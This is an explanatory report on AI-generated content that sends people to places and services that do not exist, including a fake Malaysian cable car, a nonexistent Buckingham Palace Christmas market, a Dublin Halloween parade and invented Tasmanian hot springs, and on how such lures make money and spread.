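# AI-Generated Content That Sends People to Places and Services That Do Not Exist

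## What counts as a fabricated place, and how it makes money

People choose days out, homes and shops based on pictures and text they see online, and anyone with a phone can now generate both. Some of the places in those pictures do not exist. Travellers have gone looking for a cable car at Kuak, in Malaysia, that existed only in a generated video, and fraudsters have asked traders to pay for stalls at Christmas fairs that nobody was organising. Fake rental adverts and invented reviews predate generative AI, and researchers have measured them better, so much of what can be said about the newer cases comes from comparing them with these older ones.

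A *fabricated place* is a location, event, home, shop or service that someone presents as real and available, but that does not exist or is not available from the person offering it. This includes a real flat advertised by someone its owner has never heard of. The *lure* is the post, video, article, listing or advert that leads a person to travel, pay or hand over data. *Synthetic media* means text, images, audio or video that a generative AI model produced or substantially altered. Many recent lures consist of synthetic media, but others use stolen photographs.

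On most social platforms, posts about fabricated places reach an audience through a ranking system. Each time a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, often including some from accounts the user does not follow, and estimates how likely the user is to watch, like, comment on or share each one. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Search engines give more weight to how well a page matches the query and to links from other sites, but they can also learn from what earlier users clicked. The basic ranking score does not account for whether a place exists. A fabricated image of a snowy market in front of a palace scores well for the same reasons a real one would, and comments arguing about whether the market is real may push it higher.

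Generative models produce the pictures and text that present fabricated places as real. An image generator learns from a huge number of captioned pictures which visual patterns go with which words. The most common kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges that fits the prompt. Because the model has learned palace railings and wooden stalls separately, it can combine them even if no photograph shows them together. A language model builds text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. After "the hot springs at" and the name of a small town, it may continue with details about water temperature or parking. Neither process involves looking the place up. Developers can connect a model to a search tool, which helps unless the search returns another page generated without looking the place up.

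### Four motives

*Engagement revenue is* money earned from views, clicks, shares or followers. Platforms pay some popular accounts a share of advertising income, and a large following attracts sponsors. Someone who posts a video of a fabricated place therefore earns no more from a viewer who travels to see it than from one who only watches.

*Advance-payment fraud* means taking a deposit, fee or full payment for something the fraudster will never supply. Rouane-Williams (2024), in *Warning over fake Christmas fair scam targeting Ipswich traders*, described fraudsters who advertised fictitious fairs in Facebook community groups and demanded pitch fees from local crafters. IBTimes UK's *Christmas Market Scam* (2026) describes a variant in Farnham and Dereham, in which fraudsters posed as market organisers. In these cases the market may well go ahead, but the fraudster has no pitch to sell.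 Losses are hard to estimate. *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, cites a Santander figure of £16.7m for its customers' losses to purchase scams in a year. But that figure covers goods that disappointed the buyer as well as goods that never existed, and it is not limited to AI-generated adverts.

Commission is a less obvious source of income, because the victim never pays the person who made the lure. An advert for an attractive flat that doesn't exist might tell each applicant to get a credit report from a particular company, which pays the advertiser for every customer referred. The company is real, and the report may be too.

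Careless marketing involves no intent to deceive. An organiser wants a cheerful poster, or a travel company wants fifty articles for its website, and nobody checks the output against the real place. Corry (2026), in *What is behind the rise in fake tourist attractions*, blames poorly vetted travel blogs and automated itinerary generators for turning unverified text and images into recommendations. The marketer saves labour and gains whatever ordinary trade the copy brings in.

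Which remedies work depends on the motive. If a platform stops paying an account, it removes the reason to post for views, but it doesn't stop someone who collects deposits by bank transfer. Fraud prosecutors normally have to prove dishonesty, so carelessness is usually not enough. Motive is also the hardest thing for outsiders to determine, because the same picture of a market could serve any of the four motives.

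### From a picture to a wasted journey

A lure works in four steps: someone makes it, someone distributes it, others appear to confirm it, and the victim acts on it. Different people can intervene at each step. The nonexistent Christmas market outside Buckingham Palace went through all four.

Making the picture took a prompt and a model. The maker could have stopped the hoax at this stage, and so could the company running the model, by refusing the request or by attaching provenance data, a record in the file of how the picture was made. Refusal works poorly here because a picture of a Christmas market in front of a palace is harmless in itself, and the request would be the same whether the picture was meant for a greetings card or a hoax.

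Platforms have the most power at the distribution stage. They can label a post, show it to fewer people, take it down or withhold payment from the account. If the lure is a paid advert, they can check the advertiser before accepting the money.

AFP reported, in a story carried by Arab News, that several content creators had posted generated images of the market, and that the posts circulated in languages including Thai, Portuguese, Arabic and Armenian. The later posts add no evidence, since none of the posters can have seen the market. But a reader can't tell that from a feed, so five posts look like five independent confirmations to someone deciding whether to go. Bloggers, reviewers, guidebook publishers and journalists add the same false support when they repeat a claim unchecked. Any of them can stop the claim from spreading further by phoning to check it before repeating it, and the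 owner of the real site can publish a denial where people searching for the event will find it.

The victim's action is the last step. Which? reports that Vathoulla, a fan of the royal family, saw the stalls in her Instagram feed, bought expensive train tickets to London with her sister, and found no market. She could have avoided the trip by checking with the venue, which is the first piece of advice Which? passes on from Action Fraud, the UK's reporting centre for cybercrime. The rest is to buy only from the box office or well-known ticket sites, never to pay by bank transfer, and to use a credit card or PayPal for some chance of getting the money back. Most of this advice concerns payment, but the sisters spent their money on genuine train tickets, so a bank would have had no suspicious transfer to block and no fraudster's account to freeze.

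### Authentic pictures and existing places

Whether a picture is authentic and whether the place exists are separate questions, though advice about online fakes often treats them as one. As the table shows, the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

| | The place exists and the advertiser may offer it | The place does not exist, or the advertiser may not offer it |
|---|---|---|
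| **Authentic picture** | A hotel's own photographs of its rooms | A cloned listing: a real property advert copied to another site with the fraudster's contact details |
| **Generated picture** | A village fair with a machine-made poster | The Buckingham Palace market; the Kuak cable car |

A *detector* is software that estimates from the content itself whether a machine generated it, so at best it can distinguish the rows. Distinguishing the columns takes an *existence check*, in which somebody verifies that the place or business is real and that the advertiser is entitled to offer it, wherever the pictures came from. Even a flawless detector would clear the cloned listing, because its photographs are genuine, and would flag the village fair. Provenance data has the same limit, since a reliable record that a camera took a photograph of a kitchen doesn't show who is entitled to let the flat.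 The harm that detectors and provenance data can prevent depends on how many fabricated places come with generated pictures, and a fraudster who can copy real pictures may not need to generate any.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Willy's Chocolate Experience opened in a Glasgow warehouse on 24 February 2024. A company called House of Illuminati had advertised it as an immersive family event, based without a licence on *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The advertisements used dreamlike AI-generated pictures with garbled text such as "cartchy tuns" and "a pasadise of sweet teats". Tickets cost up to £35. Families found a small bouncy castle, a few props on bare concrete, and actors improvising around a script that one of them had received the evening before. Each child was supposed to get two jelly beans and a quarter of a cup of lemonade, but the jelly beans ran out. Customers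 demanded their money back and police came. The organiser cancelled the event halfway through the opening day and later offered refunds to 850 people.

The event had a venue, a date and a cast, and the company that sold the tickets did put something on, but it was not the event shown in the pictures. It was therefore not quite a fabricated place. It belongs in the bottom left of the table with the village fair, though it was much less innocent.

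Visitors made the same comparison in November 2026, when the Kernow Christmas Market opened in Redruth, Cornwall. The advert showed decorated trees, garlands and a red carpet running between overflowing stalls. Visitors found a largely empty warehouse with fluorescent lighting, black gazebos and a handful of vendor tables, according to Comic Sands' *AI-Advertised Christmas Market Sparks Hilarious Comparisons To Disastrous Willy Wonka Experience* (2026). The market first issued a statement promising improvements and acknowledging that traders felt they had not "received quite what they were promised". A few days later, Miraflor's *Why did the Kernow Christmas Market get canceled?* (2026) reported that the organisers had cancelled all vendor bookings and promised to refund the vendors. David Rowland of Rowlands Attractions, who had made the images, called the criticism a "lesson learned".

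Accounts differ on who ran the event. LADbible's *The Willy Wonka experience has happened all over again* (2026) names Pool Market as the organiser, but Pool Market looks more like the venue. The statement that LADbible prints treats Pool Market as a host whose footfall the event was meant to increase, and when Rowlands Attractions confirmed the cancellation, it told interested vendors to book with Pool Market directly.

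On this evidence, carelessness is a better explanation than fraud. There was a market, the organisers promised refunds, and high winds had shut an adjoining winter fair that was part of what visitors missed. Anyone who generates a picture of a decorated hall knows it is not a photograph, but the carelessness lay in not making sure the real hall would be decorated to match. Checking that the event existed would not have revealed the problem in Redruth or Glasgow, since both events had real addresses. Visitors would have needed a recent photograph of the inside to spot it.

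Franco Malosso's theatre is the reverse case, and no generative model was involved. On a protected hillside at Arcugnano, near Vicenza in northern Italy, Malosso had a local firm build tiers of stone seating, then added cement columns, plaster statues and an artificial pond. According to court documents cited in Buckley's *‘A sucker born every minute’*, Malosso had applied for permission to build a garage, and one builder testified that the instruction was to "make it look old". Visitors heard that a landslide had uncovered the site and that Julius Caesar, Cleopatra and Juliet Capulet had all been there. Admission cost up to €40 ($46). Local media reported that this price was meant to put off locals, who were the people most likely to remember the hillside without a theatre, while people from out of town paid €12.

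Malosso had been advertising the site since 2014, and several sources appeared to confirm that it was genuine. All eight of its Tripadvisor reviews gave five stars. The reviewers may have been sincere, since they had enjoyed a tour with a gifted narrator and most tourists cannot tell how old a column is. Garland (2026) reports that local officials let the site into an EU-funded tourism guide and app, and Finestre sull'Arte's *Vicenza* adds that a tourism consortium had to recall a printed guidebook with several pages on it. After a report to the authorities in October 2016, a heritage official and officers from the Carabinieri's art squad inspected the site and needed only a day to establish that it was fake. A court convicted Malosso in 2019, Italy's supreme court rejected the last appeal in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 Malosso was in prison, serving two years and four months.

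The seats at Arcugnano were real, and a photograph of them would be authentic. But Malosso was selling admission to an ancient theatre that did not exist, so the case goes in the top right of the table, beside the cloned listing. Glasgow also sold admission to something that did not exist, a chocolate wonderland, but the two cases differ in degree. The false claim was the main reason to buy a ticket at Arcugnano, while Glasgow still had a children's party behind the false pictures, though a bad one. Parents who paid £35 a head may not accept this distinction.

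The supreme court rejected the argument by Malosso's lawyers that the forgery was too crude to fool anyone. The Glasgow case supports the judges, since hundreds of people bought tickets despite the misspelt nonsense in the adverts. Whether a place counts as fabricated depends on whether anyone presents it as real, not on how skilfully they do so. Marcus (2026), in *What’s behind the rise of the fake tourist attraction?*, compares Malosso's theatre with Juliet's House in Verona, which has a balcony inspired by a fictional character's, and with China's *fanggu*, villages built in a historical style. Neither counts as a fabricated place so long as visitors can learn what they are looking at. A columnist in *Il Foglio*, whom Garland cites, thought Malosso's ruins might have won praise as a Las Vegas-style attraction if he had built them legally and sold them honestly as fake.

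## A cable car in Malaysia and a Christmas market in London

The Kuak Skyride existed only in an AI-generated video of nearly three minutes, which spread on Malaysian social media in June 2025. The video looked like a television news report. In it, an AI-generated presenter from a channel called TV Rakyat introduces a new cable car at Kuak Hulu, a village in the state of Perak. Jasmine (2025), in *Elderly duo travel across Malaysia for cable car ride seen in clip*, describes its footage of people queuing at a ticket counter, visitors being interviewed, and cable cars passing over forest and grazing deer before stopping near the foot of Baling Mountain in neighbouring Kedah. Mothership's *Elderly M'sian couple travel from KL to Perak after AI video misled* (2025) also mentions a vintage museum, a restaurant with a mountain view and a deer petting zone at the end of the ride.

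People believed the video largely because it looked like a news report. A hotel worker who met an elderly couple looking for the ride wrote that the wife refused to believe the video was fake, because a reporter had appeared in it. Her reasoning would have been sound until recently, when a reporter standing in front of a ticket counter still meant that somebody had travelled there with a camera. The setting also made the video more believable, since the village, the mountain and the towns at either end of the supposed line are all real, and a viewer could have found them on a map.

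Law (2025), in *Malaysian Couple Fooled By AI Generated Video Of Fake Tourist Spot*, lists the video's mistakes. Malaysia has no station called TV Rakyat. The presenter wears a down jacket throughout, although temperatures in Kuak Hulu average 32°C, according to Law. A vehicle has a blank number plate, some words are misspelled, and a tourist supposedly from Thailand speaks fluent Malay with no Thai accent. At the end, an old woman does a handstand in the background, and Jasmine describes her legs and body merging into a "misshapen blob" before she lands on her feet. However, Law already knew the video was fake when compiling the list, and a viewer planning a holiday has less reason to study number plates. The jacket and the accent were probably the best clues for a Malaysian audience, and spotting them takes knowledge of Malaysia rather than of image generators.

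TechRadar's *AI is tricking people into traveling to places that don't exist* mentions a small logo in the corner of the video for Veo 3, Google's video generator. The logo alone doesn't prove where the video came from. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project that examined another viral Veo clip the same month, pointed out that anyone can add such a logo to an authentic video. It looked for confirmation in Google's image search, which returned the note "Made with Google AI". PetaPixel's *Malaysian Couple Tricked by AI Video Travel Hours to Fake Tourist Attraction* says only that the Kuak video appears to come from Veo 3.

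### The journey to Kuak

Nearly everything published about the couple comes from one hotel worker, who goes by Dya. On 30 June 2025 she posted on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, that an elderly couple from Kuala Lumpur had checked in and asked whether she had ridden the cable car. She thought they were joking. *Elderly Couple Travels From KL To Perak After Being Tricked By AI-Generated* (Amin, 2025) reports that she told them she was a local and that a real cable car would have kept the hotel busy with guests. This existence check did not depend on anyone noticing a deformed leg. The wife then wanted to sue the presenter, and Dya had to explain that the presenter did not exist either. The couple had not discussed the trip with their children, and told her they were too embarrassed.

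OECD's *Elderly Couple Misled by AI-Generated Video Travels for Non-Existent Cable Car Ride* (2025), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, lists more than thirty articles retelling this post in English, Chinese and Spanish. Jasmine and Sarkar (2025), in *Couple travels across country for cable car ride*, quote the couple only as Dya remembered them, so the coverage rests largely on one person's account.

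Details changed as outlets repeated the story. Jasmine gives the distance as more than 300 km, and Sarkar as a reported 370 km. Lu, in *Malaysia couple travel hours to tour site after watching AI-created video*, says the couple travelled for three hours, while a headline from the Malaysian site SAYS gives six. Mothership's figure of about four and a half hours is a Google Maps estimate for the route, not a record of this trip, but The Standard's *AI generated fake tourism video lures Malaysian couple on wild goose chase* states that the couple "had driven 4.5 hours".

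Amin and Mothership say the couple saw the video on Facebook. *Incident 1634* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's public register of harms involving AI, says it was published on TikTok. Both can be right, because the video circulated on both platforms. Leach's article for Which?, *The rise of fake days out on social media*, says the video was on Threads and the couple were on holiday in Thailand. The article is wrong about Thailand, perhaps because the video features Thai tourists.

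None of this does much to weaken Dya's account, since she had no reason to record the mileage. She described the encounter on the day it happened and linked to the video, and Amin found commenters who said they had needed to warn their own parents about it. But Dya did not name the hotel, and a touching story spreads on Threads for some of the same reasons that a fake cable car spreads on Facebook. Her account is probably true, but it is a single uncorroborated post.

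The evidence for the hired van is much weaker. PetaPixel, citing the newspaper Metro, reports that another person said online that their parents had also believed the video and had spent RM9,000 (about $2,120) on renting a van. The Standard attributes the claim to an unnamed internet user quoted by SAYS, and says the same sum covered car rentals and travel expenses. Some Taiwanese headlines on the OECD's list merged the two families and said the original couple had paid for the van. Because no report includes a receipt, a hire company or a name, the RM9,000 should not be counted in the cost of fabricated places.

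There is good evidence that the cable car does not exist. The Star's *Is a video of a cable car connecting Perak and Kedah real?* (2025) reports a denial that Baling's district officer, Yazlan Sunardie Che Yahaya, gave to the Malay-language daily *Sinar Harian*. Yazlan said that the ride "certainly does not exist". Baling's acting police chief, Ahmad Salimi Md Ali, said that checks in Baling and Pengkalan Hulu, the town at the Perak end, had found no such project.

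The police had also received no reports of losses or fraud. This fits Dya's story, because nobody had taken the couple's money under false pretences, and people too embarrassed to consult their children were unlikely to go to the police. Ahmad Salimi said that the police could act under existing laws if such content caused panic or disrupted public order, but one couple's disappointment seems to fall well short of either.

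*Sinar Harian* found that the original video had disappeared from social media. Lu reports that it was removed because of the controversy and complaints from users. By then, according to Law, several YouTubers had re-uploaded it with warnings.

The video's maker remains unknown, and the AI Incident Database names only "TV Rakyat", the invented broadcaster. Leach states as a fact that the anonymous creator promoted the video to earn money from each click, but cites no account, payment or admission. This is only a plausible inference from how other videos make money. TechRadar leaves open whether the maker meant harm or was making a misguided attempt at content creation.

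The absence of fraud reports makes advance-payment fraud unlikely, but the maker could still have wanted engagement revenue or made the video as a hobby. Veo 3 produced eight-second clips at the time, so a video of this length would have needed about twenty of them and some editing. That much work was probably deliberate, but someone showing off a new tool might also have done it. The grandmother doing a handstand could even be a joke that the maker expected viewers to catch.

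### The market outside Buckingham Palace

The fake London market grew out of a real event. On 4 September 2025, the Royal Collection Trust (2025), the charity that cares for the royal art collection, announced the first Christmas pop-up shop at the Royal Mews, the palace's stables. The shop was due to open from 14 November to 5 January and sell royal chinaware, tree decorations, miniature bottles of gin, and "seasonal drinks and nibbles". According to an AFP report carried by CTV News, the first AI-generated pictures of a market appeared later that month.

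The posts seem to have borrowed from the announcement. Lawrence, in *Why are Londoners falling for a fake Christmas market outside Buckingham Palace?*, gives the market's advertised dates as 14 November to 5 January, the same as the shop's. One post quoted in The Journal's *Tourists have flocked to a 'Christmas market' outside Buckingham Palace* gives a closing date one day later and invites readers to "imagine sipping mulled wine, wandering through fairy-lit stalls". The real shop made the fake market harder to dismiss, because someone who searched for "Buckingham Palace Christmas" and the dates would have found a genuine first-ever Christmas event at the palace and might well have stopped searching.

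The fake Christmas market may have begun with a misreading. Outlook Traveller's *Buckingham Palace Gets Festive With First-Ever Christmas Shop* says that several media outlets had mistakenly reported the shop as a Christmas market. A content creator who believed one of those reports could have asked a model to illustrate it without knowing that the market did not exist. That would be carelessness rather than a hoax, although the creator would still have been passing off an invented scene as a view of the palace. It is impossible to tell from the pictures which it was.

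The trust's press release ends with a note that the shop "is not a Christmas market" and that there will be no such market at the palace. News reports disagree about when the trust added the note, which affects what the case shows about how well denials work. The Independent's *Tourists are flocking to Buckingham Palace's 'Christmas market'* places it in the original announcement, while CTV News and Outlook Traveller describe it as a response to the confusion. The release carries only the September date, so it doesn't show whether the note was added later. If The Independent is right, an official denial was online before the first fake picture, and people still travelled. Even if the note was added later, visitors were still arriving in November after it went up.

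Lawrence describes accounts posting different generated videos and photographs on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, so deleting any one of them would have left the rest. The Journal found posts in English, in addition to the languages that AFP listed. The largest account named in the reports is london.travelers, which has 2.5 million Instagram followers and belongs to Athotel, an American travel company.

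The role of london.travelers is a little less certain than some retellings suggest. Lawrence writes that it "apparently" shared a fake image and later removed it, and The Independent credits Metro for the report. Leach says that the claim about the market spread widely through the account, which afterwards deleted its post and did not respond when Which? asked for comment. None of these reports shows that Athotel made the picture. Hello!'s *King Charles' 775-room London home leaves visitors disappointed with fake AI 'trick'* (2025) relays a BBC report that the picture's origin is unknown. An account of that size can cause most of the harm by sharing an image it did not make, since its followers presumably expect a London travel page to know what is on in London.

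Londoners had a good chance of spotting the fake. The Independent points to stalls behind the palace gates, where security rules would never allow them, and to strings of lights attached to nothing. "Where are these lights being hung from? The heavens?" asked the influencer behind Love and London, as quoted by The New Daily (2025). The influencer also noticed that a fence surrounds that part of the palace. A tourist who has never been there would find the fake harder to spot, and tourists were the most likely to plan a trip around the market.

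The evidence that people came is stronger here than at Kuak, because AFP's reporters met some of them at the palace. Brygida, a 25-year-old bank worker who had recently moved from Poland, went on a Friday in November after seeing the posts and found the usual fences instead of a market. Emma Paxton, a chemical engineer from Boston, had also believed the posts but learned days before arriving that the market did not exist. Lucas, a Frenchman living in London, found out only when the AFP reporter told him.

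Lucas had heard about the market from friends living abroad. Remedies that depend on examining or labelling pictures are hard to apply in such a case, because a friend who recommends the market in conversation passes on the place and date in good faith, but not the floating lights, the account name or any label on the post. A search for the palace's own announcement would still have helped.

No one seems to have counted how many people made the journey. Several headlines described tourists "flocking" to the palace. The most specific figure comes from a Londoner who told Metro that about 30 people were walking back and forth in the dark until they gave up. He had asked only a couple of them why they were there. Staff at the Mews told Vathoulla, the royal fan who had bought train tickets for the trip, that she was not the first to ask. Together these accounts suggest dozens of wasted visits,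 though there may have been many more.

As with the cable car, the reports don't identify anyone who profited. The Journal calls the motive unclear, and Travel Tomorrow says it is unclear who benefits. Visitors paid nothing to whoever posted the pictures, so any profit came from somewhere else.

### How creators are paid

The most direct source of income is the platform. In 2025, a YouTube channel could take a share of advertising revenue once it had 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in a year or ten million views in 90 days on Shorts, the site's short vertical videos. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program required 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, and paid only for original videos longer than a minute. A new account that posts a fake attraction earns nothing from these programs at first, but one viral video can bring it most of the way to the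 threshold, after which its later videos can earn money.

YouTube also refuses to pay for mass-produced or repetitive material, under a policy it renamed "inauthentic content" in July 2025. The policy targets channels that turn out hundreds of near-identical videos. It is poorly suited to a single elaborate fake such as the Skyride, because a video can be original and still show a place that does not exist.

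Sponsors pay for audiences too. Leach quotes earnings per post from £100 for an influencer with 1,000 to 10,000 followers up to £18,000 for one with more than a million. london.travelers has enough followers for the top band, but there is no evidence of what it charges or whether it sells posts. The picture of the market would not have earned such a fee itself, since no sponsor appeared in it. It would instead help to attract followers or keep existing ones interested, so that the account could charge more for any later sponsored post.

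Affiliate links earn the creator a commission when someone follows one and buys a product or books a hotel. Some accounts sell through the platform's own shop instead. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) asked TikTok about a set of AI-generated videos, TikTok removed 23 of them and disclosed that three of the accounts had made sales through their TikTok Shop listings. These videos did not show fabricated places, but the disclosure is useful because it comes from the company that handled the sales, while outsiders can usually see only the views and have to guess at the earnings.

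People can also make money by selling accounts. They build a following with whatever attracts attention, then sell the login to a buyer who changes the name and starts advertising something else. The large platforms generally forbid this. For these sellers, a fabricated Christmas market works as well as a real one, with the added advantage that nobody else has pictures of it. Website publishers can also earn advertising revenue from search traffic, which doesn't require followers.

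Researchers have measured the audience for this kind of content better than the income from it. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 generated images. One post with a generated image had 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook's feed showed the images to people who did not follow the pages. Some pages sent visitors to low-quality websites filled with adverts. Others tried to sell products that did not exist or to collect personal details. A third group gathered followers with no visible way of making money from them, so an outsider can infer little about an account's purpose from the lack of a sales pitch, as at Kuak. The researchers chose pages that already posted many generated images,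 so they could not estimate from this sample how common such pages were.

That study dates from the era of still images. For video, the *AI Slop Report* (2025) by Kapwing, a company that makes editing software, examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country. Of about 15,000 channels, 278 consisted entirely of what Kapwing judged to be low-quality AI video. Together they had some 63 billion views and, by Kapwing's estimate, earned about $117 million a year, or roughly $420,000 per channel. This is an outside estimate and covers only channels that had already reached the top of their national rankings. A typical account posting generated video presumably earns far less, and many must earn nothing. The report also doesn't separate fake attractions from cartoons and talking animals. It makes Leach's explanation of the Skyride more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

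### Why comments calling a post fake can spread it

Leach warns that even comments calling a post fake help it spread, because feeds rank posts by a weighted score. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. (These numbers are invented, and real systems use many more signals.) If the platform expects 10% of viewers to like a photograph of a real Christmas market and 1% to comment, the photograph scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it expects only 5% to like the palace picture but 4% to comment, mostly to complain that it is fake, the picture scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, more than double the real market's score.

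A platform could avoid this by reading the comments and counting "this is fake" against the post, but in a simple count of comments, a complaint counts the same as praise. Replies to the complaint add more comments, and people who stop to read the argument spend longer on the post, which many feeds also reward. If the account is paid for views, the people correcting the post help it earn money.

Comments warning that a video is fake can still help. The woman at Kuak told Dya that she had seen no comments under the video saying it was fake. She had apparently looked at the comments, or at least thought she would have found a warning there, so a clear one near the top might have saved the couple the drive. But it is hard to get a warning where people will see it. 404 Media describes a Veo video, styled as a news report about homeless people in Washington, that had 146,000 views. The 404 Media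 reporter had to scroll past many comments thanking President Trump and the police before finding any that called the video fake, even though Google's watermark was in the corner.

Reporting the post to the platform avoids the problem because a report doesn't add to the public discussion under it. User complaints reportedly helped get the Skyride video taken down. Another option is to publish the correction separately, as the TikTok user Kate Ovens did after going to the palace and finding, according to The Independent, locked gates, puddles and a gift shop. Views of a separate video go to the person making the correction instead of the original account. That person can also earn revenue from the engagement, and the YouTubers who uploaded the Skyride video again with warnings may have earned more from it than its maker did.

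## A parade in Dublin and hot springs in Tasmania

On the evening of 31 October 2024, a crowd, many of them in costume, waited in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. The parade began as a page on a website, MySpiritHalloween.com, while the cable car and the palace market spread as social media posts. According to Euronews (2024), people gathered along a route from Parnell Square to Temple Bar, and the supposed organiser was Macnas, a real arts company from Galway that had staged parades before. The BBC reported that the Irish police then said no parade was scheduled and asked everyone to "disperse safely".

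Most reports put the crowd in the thousands, but The Express Tribune's *Hundreds gather for a non-existent event* (2024) puts it in the hundreds. None cites a count, and some of the people on O'Connell Street on Halloween night would have been there anyway.

### How a seasonal website makes money

The business relies on people typing "Halloween parade" and the name of their city into Google each October, which a publisher can prepare for months ahead. The European Correspondent's *Spooky season 2.0* describes My Spirit Halloween as an AI-generated site that lists Halloween events worldwide and depends on visitor numbers for its revenue.

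A publisher of this kind needs a page for every city. Making one used to require paying a writer or filling in a template by hand. A language model can now produce a page in seconds, with a start time, a route and tips for parents. Most of these pages will attract few readers, but each costs so little to make that this hardly matters.

The pages then have to rank highly in search results. One titled "Dublin Halloween Parade 2024" matches the search almost word for word. Because there was no parade, there was no organiser's page to compete with it, and few councils publish pages saying that no event is planned. A real event is harder to rank for because the organiser, the city council and the local papers will all have written about it.

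Once a page appears near the top of search results, other people repeat its claims, and their links can push it higher. Euronews says the parade reached several news and social media sites through search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank well. Goosed.ie's *There’s No Dublin Halloween Parade As Fake Website Causes Confusion* debunked the site without linking to it, because a link would have helped keep it high in the rankings. Comments calling a social media post fake can also promote it, whereas a journalist can avoid this by leaving out the link.

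The site's owner, Nazir Ali, said its income came from Google Ads and affiliate marketing, according to Irish America's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade* (2024). Usually, a publisher adds Google's code to a page, Google fills the space with adverts, and the publisher gets a share of what the advertisers pay. The site therefore earns money when people read about a parade, whether or not the parade takes place.

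Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher spends $1 on each of 300 city pages and earns $5 per thousand views. The site costs $300 and breaks even at 60,000 views, which could come from one or two successful pages. If checking an event takes 15 minutes of emails and phone calls, checking all 300 would take 75 hours. That would cost far more than the pages did, and would mainly reduce the number of pages.

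### What the owner knew

Ali insisted that the listing was not a scam. He told Wired, according to The Irish Post, that AI did "10 per cent or 20 per cent" of the work and human writers did the rest. He also pointed out that a scammer could easily have sold fake tickets, while his site never mentioned any. He told BBC News NI that a content writer had made the error unwittingly and that he was "highly embarrassed and ashamed".

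Ciarán O'Connor, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies online disinformation, was less charitable. According to Futurism, he found that the site claimed to be based in Illinois, although "all signs" pointed to Pakistan. He also found that fake Facebook pages promoted the parade alongside real photographs of earlier Macnas parades and a great deal of AI-generated text. He thought the site probably existed to earn advertising revenue.

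Ali and O'Connor agree about the money. They disagree about how much of the text a machine wrote, and O'Connor's findings raise the question of whether anyone at the site knew there was no parade. The Illinois address was misleading about the publisher, not the event. The Facebook pages are stronger evidence of deceit because somebody set them up specifically to promote this parade, but a marketer who believed the listing might have done the same.

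Ali's point about tickets is a good argument that this wasn't advance-payment fraud, but a site funded by adverts doesn't need to sell tickets. It doesn't need a crowd either, and this one drew the attention of the police and the press. On this evidence, it is more likely that nobody at the site checked, or much cared, whether the parade was real than that someone planned to fill O'Connell Street.

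Such a parade could plausibly get onto a page in two ways without anyone meaning to invent it. A writer may have asked a model for an article on "this year's Dublin Halloween parade", which assumes that there is one. The model, having learned from descriptions of real parades in other cities, could then have added a typical route and starting time. Or the writer or the model may have taken an old description of a Macnas parade and changed the year. The real photographs and the name of a real organiser fit this second explanation a little better. Ali's account of a writer's mistake fits both, and nobody has published the prompt or draft that would show which is right.

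### "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026"

In July 2025, a travel company called Tasmania Tours published an article on its website that listed "Weldborough Hot Springs" among the island's seven best hot springs. Weldborough is a small town in the forests of north-east Tasmania, about 110 km from Launceston, and has never had hot springs. According to a report from The Independent carried by Newswav, the article described the pools as "rich in therapeutic minerals" and as a favourite of local hiking groups.

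Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist* (2026) notes that the same list included real springs. A careful reader who looked up one or two of the real ones would have found them and might reasonably have trusted the rest. Macnas, the easiest part of the Dublin claim to check, was also real.

The case became national news in January 2026, when the Australian broadcaster ABC reported it. Scott Hennessey, who owns Australian Tours and Cruises, the New South Wales company behind the site, told the ABC that "our AI has messed up completely". *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that the company had outsourced its marketing to a contractor. Hennessey said he normally reviewed the articles but was abroad when this one went up. He apologised, deleted the AI-written posts and said the company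 was a legitimate business.

ABC News' *Tour Website's AI Directs Visitors to Nonexistent Tasmanian Sites* (2026) also gives Hennessey's reason for using AI: a small operator needs a steady supply of new articles to compete with larger ones in search results. My Spirit Halloween published for the same reason, but it earned money from adverts on its pages, while Tasmania Tours hoped readers would book a tour. A false entry was therefore a bigger risk for Hennessey, who had a reputation and customers to lose.

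His explanation is believable, but being abroad explains only why the article went unchecked in July, not why it stayed online for about six months. He also knew that the software invented things. Ynetnews' *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania* quotes him recalling pictures of a three-legged wombat and of creatures that looked partly like crocodiles. A three-legged wombat is easy to reject, but an invented hot spring in a forest can look real, so text and pictures of plausible places need more checking than obviously absurd ones.

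Kristy Probert, who runs the Weldborough Hotel, said in a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News that the inquiries began with a couple of calls, and then people started "turning up in droves". She estimated that she was getting about five calls a day and that at least two or three people a day were arriving to look for the springs. One group had 24 people. Probert told visitors that if they could find the springs, the beers were on her. The local river is freezing, and the people usually in it are prospectors in wetsuits looking for sapphires and tin.

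The New Daily (2026) described this as "hundreds of tourists" who were "reportedly flocking" to the town. At two or three arrivals a day, reaching a hundred people would take five to seven weeks, or at least a week less with the party of 24. The article was online long enough for a few hundred people to have come, but only if the busy period lasted for months, and Probert described a slow start. No report mentions her keeping a tally. "Dozens, possibly more" would be a safer description, though it would still rely on one hotelier's memory.

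### When the chatbot is the source

Euronews (2026) opened its report on Weldborough with a remark about travellers who use AI to plan their trips, but in this case the company had used AI. The reported source was an ordinary web page that anyone could read, complain about and eventually get removed. A traveller who asks a chatbot directly may be told about a fabricated place that nobody has published.

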